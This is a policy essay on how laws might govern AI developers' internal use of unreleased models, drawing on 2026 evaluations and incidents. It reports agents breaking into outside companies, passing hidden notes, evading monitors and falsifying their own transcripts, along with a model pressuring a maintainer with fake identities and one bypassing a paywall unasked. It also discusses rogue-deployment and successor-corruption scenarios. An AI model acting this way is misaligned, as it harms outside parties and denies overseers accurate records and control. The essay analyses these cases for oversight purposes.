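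Anthropic estimated in the spring that its scores had risen by about 29 points a year since Claude Opus 4.5, compared with about 15.5 a year before that. A 5-point gap is about two months of progress at the faster rate, and would have been about four months at the older one.

A two-month lead is real, but I would not call it large. A rule triggered by release would usually apply to a model of this kind only a couple of months late. The gap matters more for models that a company never releases, since the rule would never apply to them.

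The index also measures only how good a model is, not how much of it a company can run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. Even if the true figure is far lower, a company running the same model as its customers could still get much more research out of it.

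Mowshowitz also points out that the public record of Anthropic's models omitted some powerful ones and gave a misleading picture of how fast the company was moving. Anyone looking only at the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument is hard to sustain once the unreleased models are included.

### What it means that Claude writes the code

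Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on its own use of AI. The company reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. Useful code also does not always advance research. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes presumably helped customers, but fewer errors do not make the next model more capable.

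Even when AI writes code for research, it speeds up only part of the work. Suppose researchers at Alder, the invented developer that releases nothing, spend half their time writing code and the other half choosing experiments, waiting for chips and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster and changes nothing else, a 16-week project takes 9 weeks, which is less than twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into it, since people now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude produces it.

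Staff estimates have a similar weakness. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research criticized the company for not making clear what the figure meant or how far it believed it. By October, in informal Slack polls that Brinsa describes, staff estimated that the best internal model sped them up about 12 times on average. Nothing else in METR's evidence suggests that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times faster.

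### Can AI do the research itself?

Claude does very well when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as speedups of a real training run, because they depend on how much the starting code can be improved.

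In a more ambitious experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored them by how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

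The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic selected 129 moments because the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, then asked its models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 moments where the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

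Open-ended research is a harder test. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which researchers gave agents the central question of a good unpublished paper, six days, and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors graded the results and rejected both.

Although the results come from only two cases and models have been improving quickly, they make it unlikely that the companies had automated the inventive part of AI research by the autumn of 2026. METR reached a similar view from inside Anthropic, finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers there described "signs of life".

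### Faster research with people in charge

AI can speed up a company's research without coming up with the ideas itself. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports a similar trend at OpenAI, where the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI noted that its staff had also gained more compute over the same period, so better coding agents may explain only part of the increase.

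METR's overall estimate is that Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast after October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers what people and AI achieve together, and it applies to well-specified tasks. In METR's main analysis, scores on the index rose 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

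The figure could be too high for several reasons. Anthropic may have had a slow spell before October 2025, which would make an ordinary recovery look like an acceleration. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But its estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the speedup is a guess, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a share. If that guess is right, a year at October's pace brings an extra year of progress, with nearly ten months of it due to AI.

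Most, but not all, of METR's team accepted the central estimate. Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation. But readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster.

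Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on such decisions. According to Brinsa, the public version stated that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but most readers would have taken it to mean a factor well below 2.

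Anthropic would keep much of this speedup even if it used only models it had already released, because those are just a couple of months behind its unreleased ones. Here, release rules mainly miss how Anthropic uses the model, whether or not customers have it too. A regulator might examine Claude Fable 5 thoroughly as a product and learn nothing about the work it does on its successor.

### Models that reached other people's systems

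METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that testing before release is the wrong approach to AI safety. That approach suits cars and toys, where the main risk is to the customer. In 2026, several developers gave examples of AI harming people who were not customers.

*We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had passed notes to one another for months beforehand, and that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. In September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had hacked three companies during its own testing. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists Google's announcement that Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems in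 May.

Bot Mutiny notes two further cases. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. Axios reported the other case, in which Claude was doing ordinary work on an internal statistics project at Anthropic and bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia, although nobody had asked it to. Anthropic says Claude reached only aggregate counts and no individual voter records.

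| Models | Testing or working use? | What they reached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, July 2026 | Testing inside the company | Hugging Face and a second company |
| Anthropic's, disclosed July 2026 | Testing inside the company | Three companies |
| Google's, May 2026 | Unclear | Three companies |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Testing by the UK AI Security Institute | The maintainer of a real software project |
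| Claude, Georgia vote counts | Working use inside Anthropic | Paywalled public data |

Only the Georgia case clearly fits the usual definition of internal deployment, and it was the mildest of the five. The other four are good evidence that a model can harm outsiders even if no customer has used it. They are weaker evidence for a rule that takes effect when internal use begins, since a company testing a model isn't necessarily using it in its own work. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose duties that cover all of a company's activities, which would apply to both testing and internal use.

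The incidents also did not all involve secret, superior models. According to Gioino, Anthropic acknowledged that the Claude models in its tests lacked the monitoring and filters that customers' versions have, so the relevant difference may have been the set-up rather than the model. Approving the public version under a release rule would have given officials little information about the version used in the tests.

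### Safeguards that stay off inside

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, gave a more general warning at a Washington briefing on September 29. Chan said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this may have contributed to some of the recent incidents, though he did not name one.

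The day before, Chan and Manning had published a paper on the risk that AI will rapidly accelerate its own development. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Unlike the paper, which concerns the future, the briefing was mostly about what was already going wrong.

The companies have largely confirmed Chan's account of tests. OpenAI said that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Disabling safeguards can be sensible, because a company learns little about how well a model can hack if a filter makes the model refuse. But it leaves the test environment as the only barrier between the model and outside computers.

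It is harder to establish whether safeguards are also missing in everyday work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this. A flawed monitor is still better than none, so the findings support a milder version of Chan's warning.

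The broadest study so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their best internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information on how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as agents running autonomously without human knowledge. According to 80,000 Hours, the tester inside Anthropic found the models "comically bad" at key parts of the process and thought they could not do meaningful damage for now.

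That reassurance dates from the spring, and the companies have trained several stronger models since. The summer's break-ins show that agents can at least escape and do some damage, but not that they can hide inside a company for long while pursuing their own plans.

### A misaligned model that shapes its successors

The most serious fears about internal use come from two scenarios that Stix and colleagues set out for Apollo Research in 2025. In one, which resembles the AI Futures Project's scenario, a company lets a misaligned model do much of its AI research. The model weakens the company's oversight and passes its aims on to later models, until people can no longer correct them.

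The first step has happened, at least in part. Companies give their models a large role in building the next ones, as Anthropic's code figures show. There is also evidence that these models sometimes act against their developers' wishes. OpenAI's agents broke out to cheat on a test, and Manning said they tried to cover their tracks and alter the transcripts of their reasoning. But a model could cheat on a test without having a lasting goal that it would try to pass on to its successors.

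A developer could also plausibly fail to notice. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". Cotra adds that when a model does well on alignment tests, outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made it trustworthy or taught it to game the tests.

The intermediate step, in which a model deliberately shapes its successor's aims, is conjecture, and none of the 2026 incidents involved it. METR found that AI cannot yet do the most important parts of training by itself, which suggests that people would still have many chances to intervene. However, a model could tamper with part of a project without running all of it.

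The scenario could happen without a scheming model. Anthropic suggests that the rare faults in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. I find this version more plausible because it requires only ordinary errors and careless checking. No one knows how quickly such faults would accumulate or whether people would catch them first.

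METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The current risk from a company's models can therefore be low even when the company is close to the point where its own policy calls for more caution.

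### Power gathered out of sight

In the other scenario, the models stay under human control, but too few people hold that control. A company automates its research, each generation of models speeds up work on the next, and the company gains enormous economic and perhaps political power before governments realize what has happened. A disloyal executive or a small faction might then use that power against everyone else. *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario from 2025, is similar. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes it as a scenario in which only the leading company and a few senior officials see the intelligence explosion, while the public uses models that are months behind.

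There is some evidence of secrecy. Outsiders learned how fast Anthropic was moving only because the company gave METR access, and they saw the conclusions but not most of the supporting data. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. But a company trying to hide its progress would probably not have invited METR, and METR published its findings a week after the work ended.

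There is much less evidence that a lead would turn into power. A company with a two-month lead and strong rivals cannot dominate an economy. The lead would have to grow, and it might do so even if the company kept models in-house no longer than it does now. At 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, two months equals about 5 points. If the pace doubled again, it would equal nearly 10. But competitors would be accelerating too, and nobody knows whether the leader would pull away.

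These differences affect which duties are justified. The break-ins alone justify secure test environments, complete logs and compulsory incident reports, which are a small burden compared with the harm to companies that never agreed to take part in a test. A long waiting period is a much heavier burden, and the case for it depends mostly on how the acceleration develops. For now, the public evidence on that consists largely of one evaluator's judgement about one company.

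## Where does research end and regulated internal use begin?

Some duties, such as keeping complete logs, can apply from the first day of training, but others depend on definitions. A law that requires a risk assessment before internal use must define when that use begins, and a law that delays a model's use in AI research must define AI research. Both are hard to define for a model that never goes on sale.

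### Models without a launch day

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* quotes Anthropic's description of how it began using Claude Opus 4.6. Late in training, the company put several snapshots of the model into "provisional internal use and evaluation, with increasingly broad uptake". Staff were testing the model and relying on it during the same period, and no day was obviously the launch. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 24-hour review marked the start of internal use more clearly. A law could require every company to hold such a review and record the date, but it would still have to limit how much the company could use the model before the review.

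Kwon and Casper find two gaps here. The first is unclear scope. A model that speeds up work on its successor could count as research or as operational use, depending on whether you go by the company's description or by what the model does. Where a law exempts research, as the EU's AI Act partly does, the company has a reason to call it research. The second gap is that laws tie assessments to particular moments, while an internal system may change every day.

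Neither the California nor the New York law defines what it means to use a model "extensively" inside the company. The word could refer to how long staff have used the model, how much they use it, how many other systems it connects to, or how far the company depends on its output. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Trahan has since proposed to revise, drops the word. A large developer's framework would have to cover how the developer decides "whether to internally utilize" each frontier model. This is an improvement because it avoids disputes over how much use is extensive, but people could still disagree about whether an engineer who asks a half-trained model to debug its own training run is using the model or developing it.

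### Five tests for "extensive" use

Suppose a legislature wants to keep the word and define it. Alder, the invented company that releases nothing, gives a promising checkpoint to its safety testers on March 1, 2027. The legislature could choose among five plausible tests, which would start Alder's duties on very different days.

| Test, with an invented threshold | What happens at Alder | Duty starts |
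|---|---|---|
| First use outside safety testing | A researcher asks the model to debug a training run | March 3 |
| Permission to start experiments without approval | The model gets access to the cluster | March 15 |
| Running the model has used 1% as much compute as training it | A fleet of agents reaches the limit | April 10 |
| 500 employees have used it | Alder opens it to most departments | May 5 |
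| It leads a quarter of the company's research | Alder's half-yearly figures show this | August 20 |

If Alder starts training the next model in July, the last test applies only after this model has finished helping to design its successor.

Counting users is the simplest test, and it would catch an assistant that the whole company consults, but it misses agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI ran about 10,000 for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. A small team could direct that many agents. Alder could also stay below 500 users by giving access to 499 people, or by having everyone else send requests through a shared agent.

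A limit on the total compute spent running a model would cover those fleets, however Alder described their work. Kwon and Casper think such a limit would be harder to evade, and it would also cap how much a company could run a model before meeting the law's security requirements. But total compute is a poor measure of risk. An agent might need only a few minutes to disable a monitor, while sorting millions of harmless documents could use up the whole allowance. Alder might also fine-tune the model slightly and restart the count by treating the result as a new model, so the count would have to cover every version from the same pretraining run. Or Alder could train a smaller model to imitate the large one and give the smaller one most of the work.

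A permissions test covers a powerful agent from the day it receives its permissions, even if it has only one user. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies keep lists of what AI systems may do with different levels of human approval, including none. Someone would have to choose which actions to list and collect the information from every team. Pistillo and colleagues would also measure how much compute agents can assign to experiments on their own, and would treat agents that can coordinate as one group, so that a company couldn't avoid the test by dividing a dangerous set of permissions among ten agents. The test misses advice, because a model with no permissions can still suggest a training method that a researcher then implements. Alder could also avoid the test by having an employee approve every experiment, even if that meant approving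 300 in an afternoon.

The share of research that AI does is closer to what people worry about. Researchers have proposed a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4 ("AI leads"), AI does most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the result. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February 2026 and 26% in August. A California agency has recommended requiring companies to report such figures.

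However, a company-wide average can hide the most important project. People may be somewhat involved in most of Alder's work while AI leads every task in one line of research. A new model used only on that project would account for a tiny share of the company's total. Alder could also shrink the share by counting more routine human work as research. The threshold also has to be high enough to distinguish anything, since over 90% of Anthropic's AI R&D work is already at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction.

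Of the five tests, first use outside safety testing would apply earliest and be the hardest to avoid by accident. It would still miss harm during testing, such as OpenAI's July escape, and Alder could call its research "evaluation" to delay when the test applies. It would also cover an employee asking the model to tidy meeting notes. Requiring a month of risk assessment for that use would be excessive, but requiring a dated, one-page notice would be reasonable.

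As Kwon and Casper describe the basic trade-off, criteria based on what a system does fit the risk well but depend on the company's own account, while mechanical limits are easier to verify but cover some systems they shouldn't. A statute could combine the two by requiring the notice when a system is first used outside testing and the full assessment when it is granted any permission on a published list. A compute limit would cover companies that stop just short of granting a listed permission.

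### Does a coding agent count as self-improvement?

Even a good definition of "use" leaves open which uses are AI research. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Ben Lorica (2026) asks whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline would count as recursive self-improvement. He asks the same about an agent that also runs experiments and selects the best results. Lorica, who is wary of new regulation, isn't sure what a ban would prohibit without a clear definition.

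The broadest answer uses the ordinary meaning of AI R&D, which Chan and colleagues take to include choosing ideas, designing and running experiments, and analysing the results, for both safety and capabilities research. Designing experiments includes writing code and generating data, so Lorica's coding agent counts from its first day of use. This definition covers almost all the work that matters, but also many trivial tasks, such as correcting a label on a chart. It may still miss work that helps research indirectly, like improving the software that serves customers and then using it to run research agents. Alder could exploit this gap by moving its pipeline engineers into an infrastructure department.

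Adding the word "autonomously" narrows the definition. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act of August 2026 would have a federal centre track how AI systems "autonomously research and develop subsequent AI models". A coding agent whose changes all go to an engineer for approval probably would not be covered. The bill would also let federal evaluators ask for estimates of how much work AI completed without human review, which would give companies a reason to count a quick glance as a review.

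Recursive self-improvement in the strict sense is narrower still. Pistillo and colleagues consider the handover of research complete only when AI agents develop their successors with no human direction, execution, review or authorization. Anthropic reports that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of AI R&D it has measured. A ban using this definition would therefore cover nothing Anthropic does today, and any company could comply indefinitely by having one person give nominal approval.

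The term "recursive self-improvement" can also be too broad. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) covers systems ranging from those that revise their own outputs to those that conduct AI research. A statute that used the term this broadly might cover a chatbot that checks its answer before replying. In June, the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published an amendment that lists "recursively self-improving AI" alongside hacking and misalignment as an indicator of "ambition" in an AI process. This wording treats self-improvement as a trait of the model, although it depends at least as much on what the company lets the model do.

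Lorica suggests separating a bounded improvement from one that improves the process for making further improvements. The distinction is sensible, but if an agent makes Alder's training pipeline 5% faster, the change could fit either category. The gain is small and happens once, but every later model is trained with that pipeline. Pistillo and colleagues offer a more usable test, which is to look at each line of research separately and flag any in which AI leads every task.

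| Definition | An agent speeds up the pipeline and an engineer approves each change | An agent runs experiments and keeps the best results, for a goal people set | Agents choose the goal, do the work and approve the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI use in AI R&D | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Autonomous development of later models | Probably not | Arguable | Counts |
| A line of research in which AI leads every task | Only if AI leads the remaining tasks too | Counts if people only supervise | Counts |
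| No human involvement at all | No | No | Counts |

How much the ambiguity matters depends on the consequences of being covered. The Whitesides bill only gathers information, and the office of Rep. Harrigan, its co-sponsor, stresses that it creates no new mandates and keeps participation voluntary, so a broad definition there places little burden on companies. Lorica's objection is much stronger against a ban, a waiting period, or Amodei's speed limit, where the same definition determines whether an engineer may use the best available tool.

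Legislators could avoid some of this difficulty by regulating decisions instead of research. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies disclose which decisions they reserve for people. These could include approving a costly training run, deploying a model internally, weakening the oversight of agents, and choosing a checkpoint as the basis for further development. If a law reserved these decisions for people, Lorica's coding agent could improve the pipeline freely, but a person would have to start the large run that used it. But Alder could technically comply by having a tired manager accept whatever the agents recommended. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting.

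### Daily changes and the March system

Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and adjusts daily through February. To put numbers on it, suppose Alder's system scores 100 on a test of research ability at the end of January. Each day in February, Alder fine-tunes it or adds a tool, and the score rises by 2%. Alder's framework defines a change as material if it raises the score by at least 10%. None of the 28 changes meets that definition, so Alder has followed its own rule even though the system scores 174 on March 1.

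The flaw is that Alder compares each version with the previous day's. If it had to compare each version with the last one it assessed, the system would cross the 10% line on February 5 and need a new assessment every five days after that. With a 25% line, it would need two assessments in the month, on February 12 and February 24. Wang's proposal for filing checkpoints uses the same kind of comparison. The rule would also have to apply to copies, so that six variants of the January system all kept the January version as their baseline for comparison.

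If Alder connects the system to its training cluster on February 9, the system will be able to do far more damage, but its test score may not change. A new permission should therefore trigger a review regardless of the score.

Reviews on fixed dates are the easiest to enforce, because an official can see that a document is late. But a company's use of AI can change greatly between reviews. Claude's share of leading research at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26% in about the time it takes to file two quarterly summaries. Reviews after particular events follow the risk more closely. Kwon and Casper suggest triggers such as a newly shown ability to deceive, a new kind of high-stakes task, or a pattern of worrying incidents. However, the company can then argue that the event never happened. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a provider must reassess when it has "reasonable grounds to believe"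 that changes have "materially undermined" its case for safety, but a company that measures little will seldom have such grounds.

Reviewing every checkpoint leaves little to argue about, because it's clear whether the weights have changed. But it would be very demanding for a system like Alder's. If each day's version had to wait ten days, testers would have ten versions in progress at once and staff would always be using one that was ten days old. Alder would probably respond by updating the weights less often and making more of its changes through tools and prompts, which a review of checkpoints doesn't cover.

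For now, the developer mostly decides which changes to a model are material. California's law requires a framework to explain how the developer determines when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", which leaves the standard to the developer. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law also doesn't define a "material modification" of the framework. The developer knows its system best, but it also bears the burden of every change it calls material, so it is a poor choice to have the final word.

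The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial modification" of a model. The July text defines that term as "a significant change in how such model is deployed", and "deploy" means making the model available to a third party. Alder never deployed its system, so the Under Secretary would have no clear power to apply the criteria to what Alder did in February. Adding "or used internally" to the definition of "substantial modification" would fix this. The regulator could then set the automatic triggers, such as listed permissions and cumulative gains. The company would judge only the remaining changes, and an auditor would check a sample of those it dismissed.

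### What company-wide duties avoid

Ball and Ramakrishnan's entity-based approach avoids many of these questions. Alder can secure its research, log its agents' activity and report incidents without knowing when any model entered use. Several provisions of the FRONTIER Act work the same way. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes yearly compliance audits for large developers and, for very large ones, continuing assessment by an independent organization that can see unredacted records at any time. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a frontier developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model. Alder could not avoid such an order by claiming that its model was still in development.

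Any duty that concerns a particular model again requires a line between research and internal use. Alder can't assess a model before first use without a definition of first use, and the decision "whether to internally utilize" a model has to be made on a particular day. The regular reports that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest don't depend on such a day, but someone would have to decide which new capabilities are "major", which again raises the question of materiality.

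Even the test for which companies the law covers can depend on what counts as research. The FRONTIER Act's large tier requires at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, including training, modification and evaluation. If a company spends $300 million running coding agents on its training pipeline, its accountants face Lorica's question in another form. But the answer matters only for companies near the threshold, and they have to settle it far less often than a company that must classify every project. (Alder would pass the spending test easily but miss the tier anyway, because the bill also requires more than $50 million of revenue.)

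Company-wide logs would also help enforce the model-specific duties. If Alder claimed that its model was still a research prototype in April, an examiner could check the logs to see how many projects already depended on it. That evidence would be enough to fine Alder for a missing assessment, but by then the model would already have done the work that the assessment was meant to precede.

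## How could a regulator know what a company runs internally?

An examiner can check a company's logs only if she knows that the law applies to the company and which model to ask about. If the model is used only internally, she usually has to learn both from the company.

Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular. A regulator normally establishes that the law covers an activity before it demands information, checks compliance and enforces the rules. To establish that the law covers internal use, the regulator needs facts such as how much compute went into a model, but it can demand those facts only from companies it already knows are covered. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a company could run a very capable model for years without joining the testing program. Kwon and Casper think only a whistleblower or an eventual release would reveal this.

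### Finding the companies

A financial trigger makes the companies much easier to find. Nobody can spend $1 billion a year on AI research without investors, chip suppliers and a large staff knowing, so an official could list likely candidates from news reports and ask each for its accounts. Training compute is harder to observe from outside, because one run of 10^26 operations looks much like a thousand small experiments on the same chips.

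From January 2027, New York will require companies to identify themselves by registering. California has no register and, as Kwon and Casper note, relies on officials to identify the companies on their own. But New York's filing doesn't list a developer's models, so an official still wouldn't know which ones to ask about.

A register also works mainly on companies that mean to comply. One with a $6 billion budget, like the invented developer Alder, would owe New York $365,000 for a year's silence, which it spends in about half an hour. (Alder itself wouldn't have to register if it had no revenue, because New York, like California, covers only developers with more than $500 million.)

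### Listing the models

The next step is to require each company to list its internal models, with the compute used for each one, the date staff first used it, the model it came from and the permissions it has. Companies can do this. Anthropic, for example, gave METR enough information to place four unreleased models on a timeline.

Charnock and colleagues expect that a company would have to build an inventory of this kind before it could report on internal use, and that most of the cost would come at this stage. They considered asking companies how many internal deployments are active and how long each has run, but ranked these questions below what the models do and how much freedom they have. That ranking makes sense for judging risk, but the questions about deployments should come first when the aim is to find a model the company has left out, because an official can check a list against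 other records but can't check a general description of "our internal models".

A company could leave a model off the inventory or enter it as a minor variant of another. Alder might list one model and keep six versions of it, including one with no safeguards. To prevent this, the inventory would need an entry for every pretraining run and for every variant with its own permissions.

### What a regular report could contain

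The American state laws already require companies to provide confidential summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper object that officials get only the summaries, without the test data, methods or raw incident logs behind them, and have no technical way to check what they read. Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of more specific content.

| Category | What the company would report | What outsiders would learn | Danger of disclosing it |
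|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to released ones, a few benchmark scores, and the share of in-house inference that goes to internal models | How far and how fast internal models are pulling ahead | Rivals learn the research strategy and may speed up in response |
| Usage | The models' tasks, how long they work unsteered, and how many changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews | How much harm an internal accident could do | Rivals learn valuable working methods, and the public may be alarmed |
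| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other safeguards, how the company stress-tested them, and results of misalignment tests | Whether the safeguards suit the risk | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn where the weak points are |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, how staff raise concerns, and how the rules change | Whether the company has planned for insider misuse and other threats | Companies may avoid examining themselves closely, or excuse weak rules by pointing to weaker rivals |

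Charnock and colleagues' main answer to these dangers is for companies to publish a general account and send the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. A company could also delay publishing how its models are related, and report trends in compute use instead of exact amounts. This protects secrets fairly well, but a regulator may still dislike what it reads. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies benefit from finding problems before they become incidents.

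If companies won't report everything at once, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: the behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond to them, how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The share of changes reviewed is especially useful because an auditor could compare it with the records of who approved each change, though those records wouldn't show how carefully the changes were reviewed.

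Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders can't easily verify such reports, but think companies have little incentive to mislead, since a written record could later be used against them. That risk should deter outright lies, though it does less to deter careful wording, such as Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2" when its private estimate was just below 2.

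An accurate figure can also give false reassurance. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitors that read OpenAI's models' reasoning did not run on the hacking tests that led to the July escape. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

Expert readers can catch weak reasoning in a report even if they can't check every fact. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D. Among other things, it criticized the sample size and framing of a staff survey. An official who had only a short summary probably could not have noticed these problems.

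### Incidents and whistleblowers

A regulator can learn from incident reports that something has gone wrong, but little about the months of ordinary use beforehand. A company can only report incidents it notices, and Anthropic at first missed the break-ins during its own hacking tests.

Even a company that investigates honestly may have poor records. METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts of OpenAI's July incident. Charnock, Williams and colleagues add that the agents had learned to falsify records of their own actions, which affected about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. A company that wanted to mislead officials could decide that an event fell outside the legal definition of an incident.

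Whistleblowers can reveal internal uses of models that a company has not declared. Kwon and Casper report that SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and to update them monthly on the investigation. The law protects employees whose job involves judging or dealing with the risk of serious safety incidents. That presumably includes safety testers, but it might not include the engineers who keep the training cluster running, who would be among the first to notice an undocumented run. New York's law has no equivalent protections.

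To report a problem, an employee must also recognize it, understand that it matters legally and accept some risk to her career. A company can make reports less likely by telling very few people about a project. It also has ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, so a regulator would find it hard to tell why a project was kept secret.

### Records of computing use

An undeclared model still needs chips. Suppose Alder has 200,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Over a 90-day quarter, they provide 18 million chip-days of work (a chip-day is one chip running for a day). A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 16% of the total. If Alder could show what its chips were doing for 99% of that time, the remaining 1% would be too little for a secret run of that size. Alder's more efficient successor model, trained with 8 × 10^25 operations,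 would take 13%, so Alder could not hide that run either, even though it falls below the legal threshold.

Using a finished model can take much less computing than training one. A team of agents running on 1,000 chips all quarter would use 90,000 chip-days, or 0.5% of the quarter's computing, which could fall within the unexplained 1%. Computing records are therefore better at revealing secret training than secret use.

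Alder could try to hide a training run by recording it as many small experiments. Yearly or quarterly totals wouldn't expose this, but the software that assigns jobs to chips keeps a more detailed record. A large run finished within the quarter would occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days, while experiments start and stop. Alder could also rent chips through another company, so an official would also want purchase records, cloud bills and electricity data from suppliers.

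Good records may not exist yet. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that METR found developers vary in how thoroughly they track internal compute. The disclosure scheme's figure for inference would help only a little, because it is a share, which shows a trend but not how many chips are unaccounted for. A law would first have to require detailed records. The cap on research compute that Larsen and Dean propose would also need them.

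### What outside auditors usually see

Most outside testing has covered a single model, through a remote interface, shortly before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that evaluators often get limited access, little information and not much time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

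Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit from this conclusion, but its point about timing is right.

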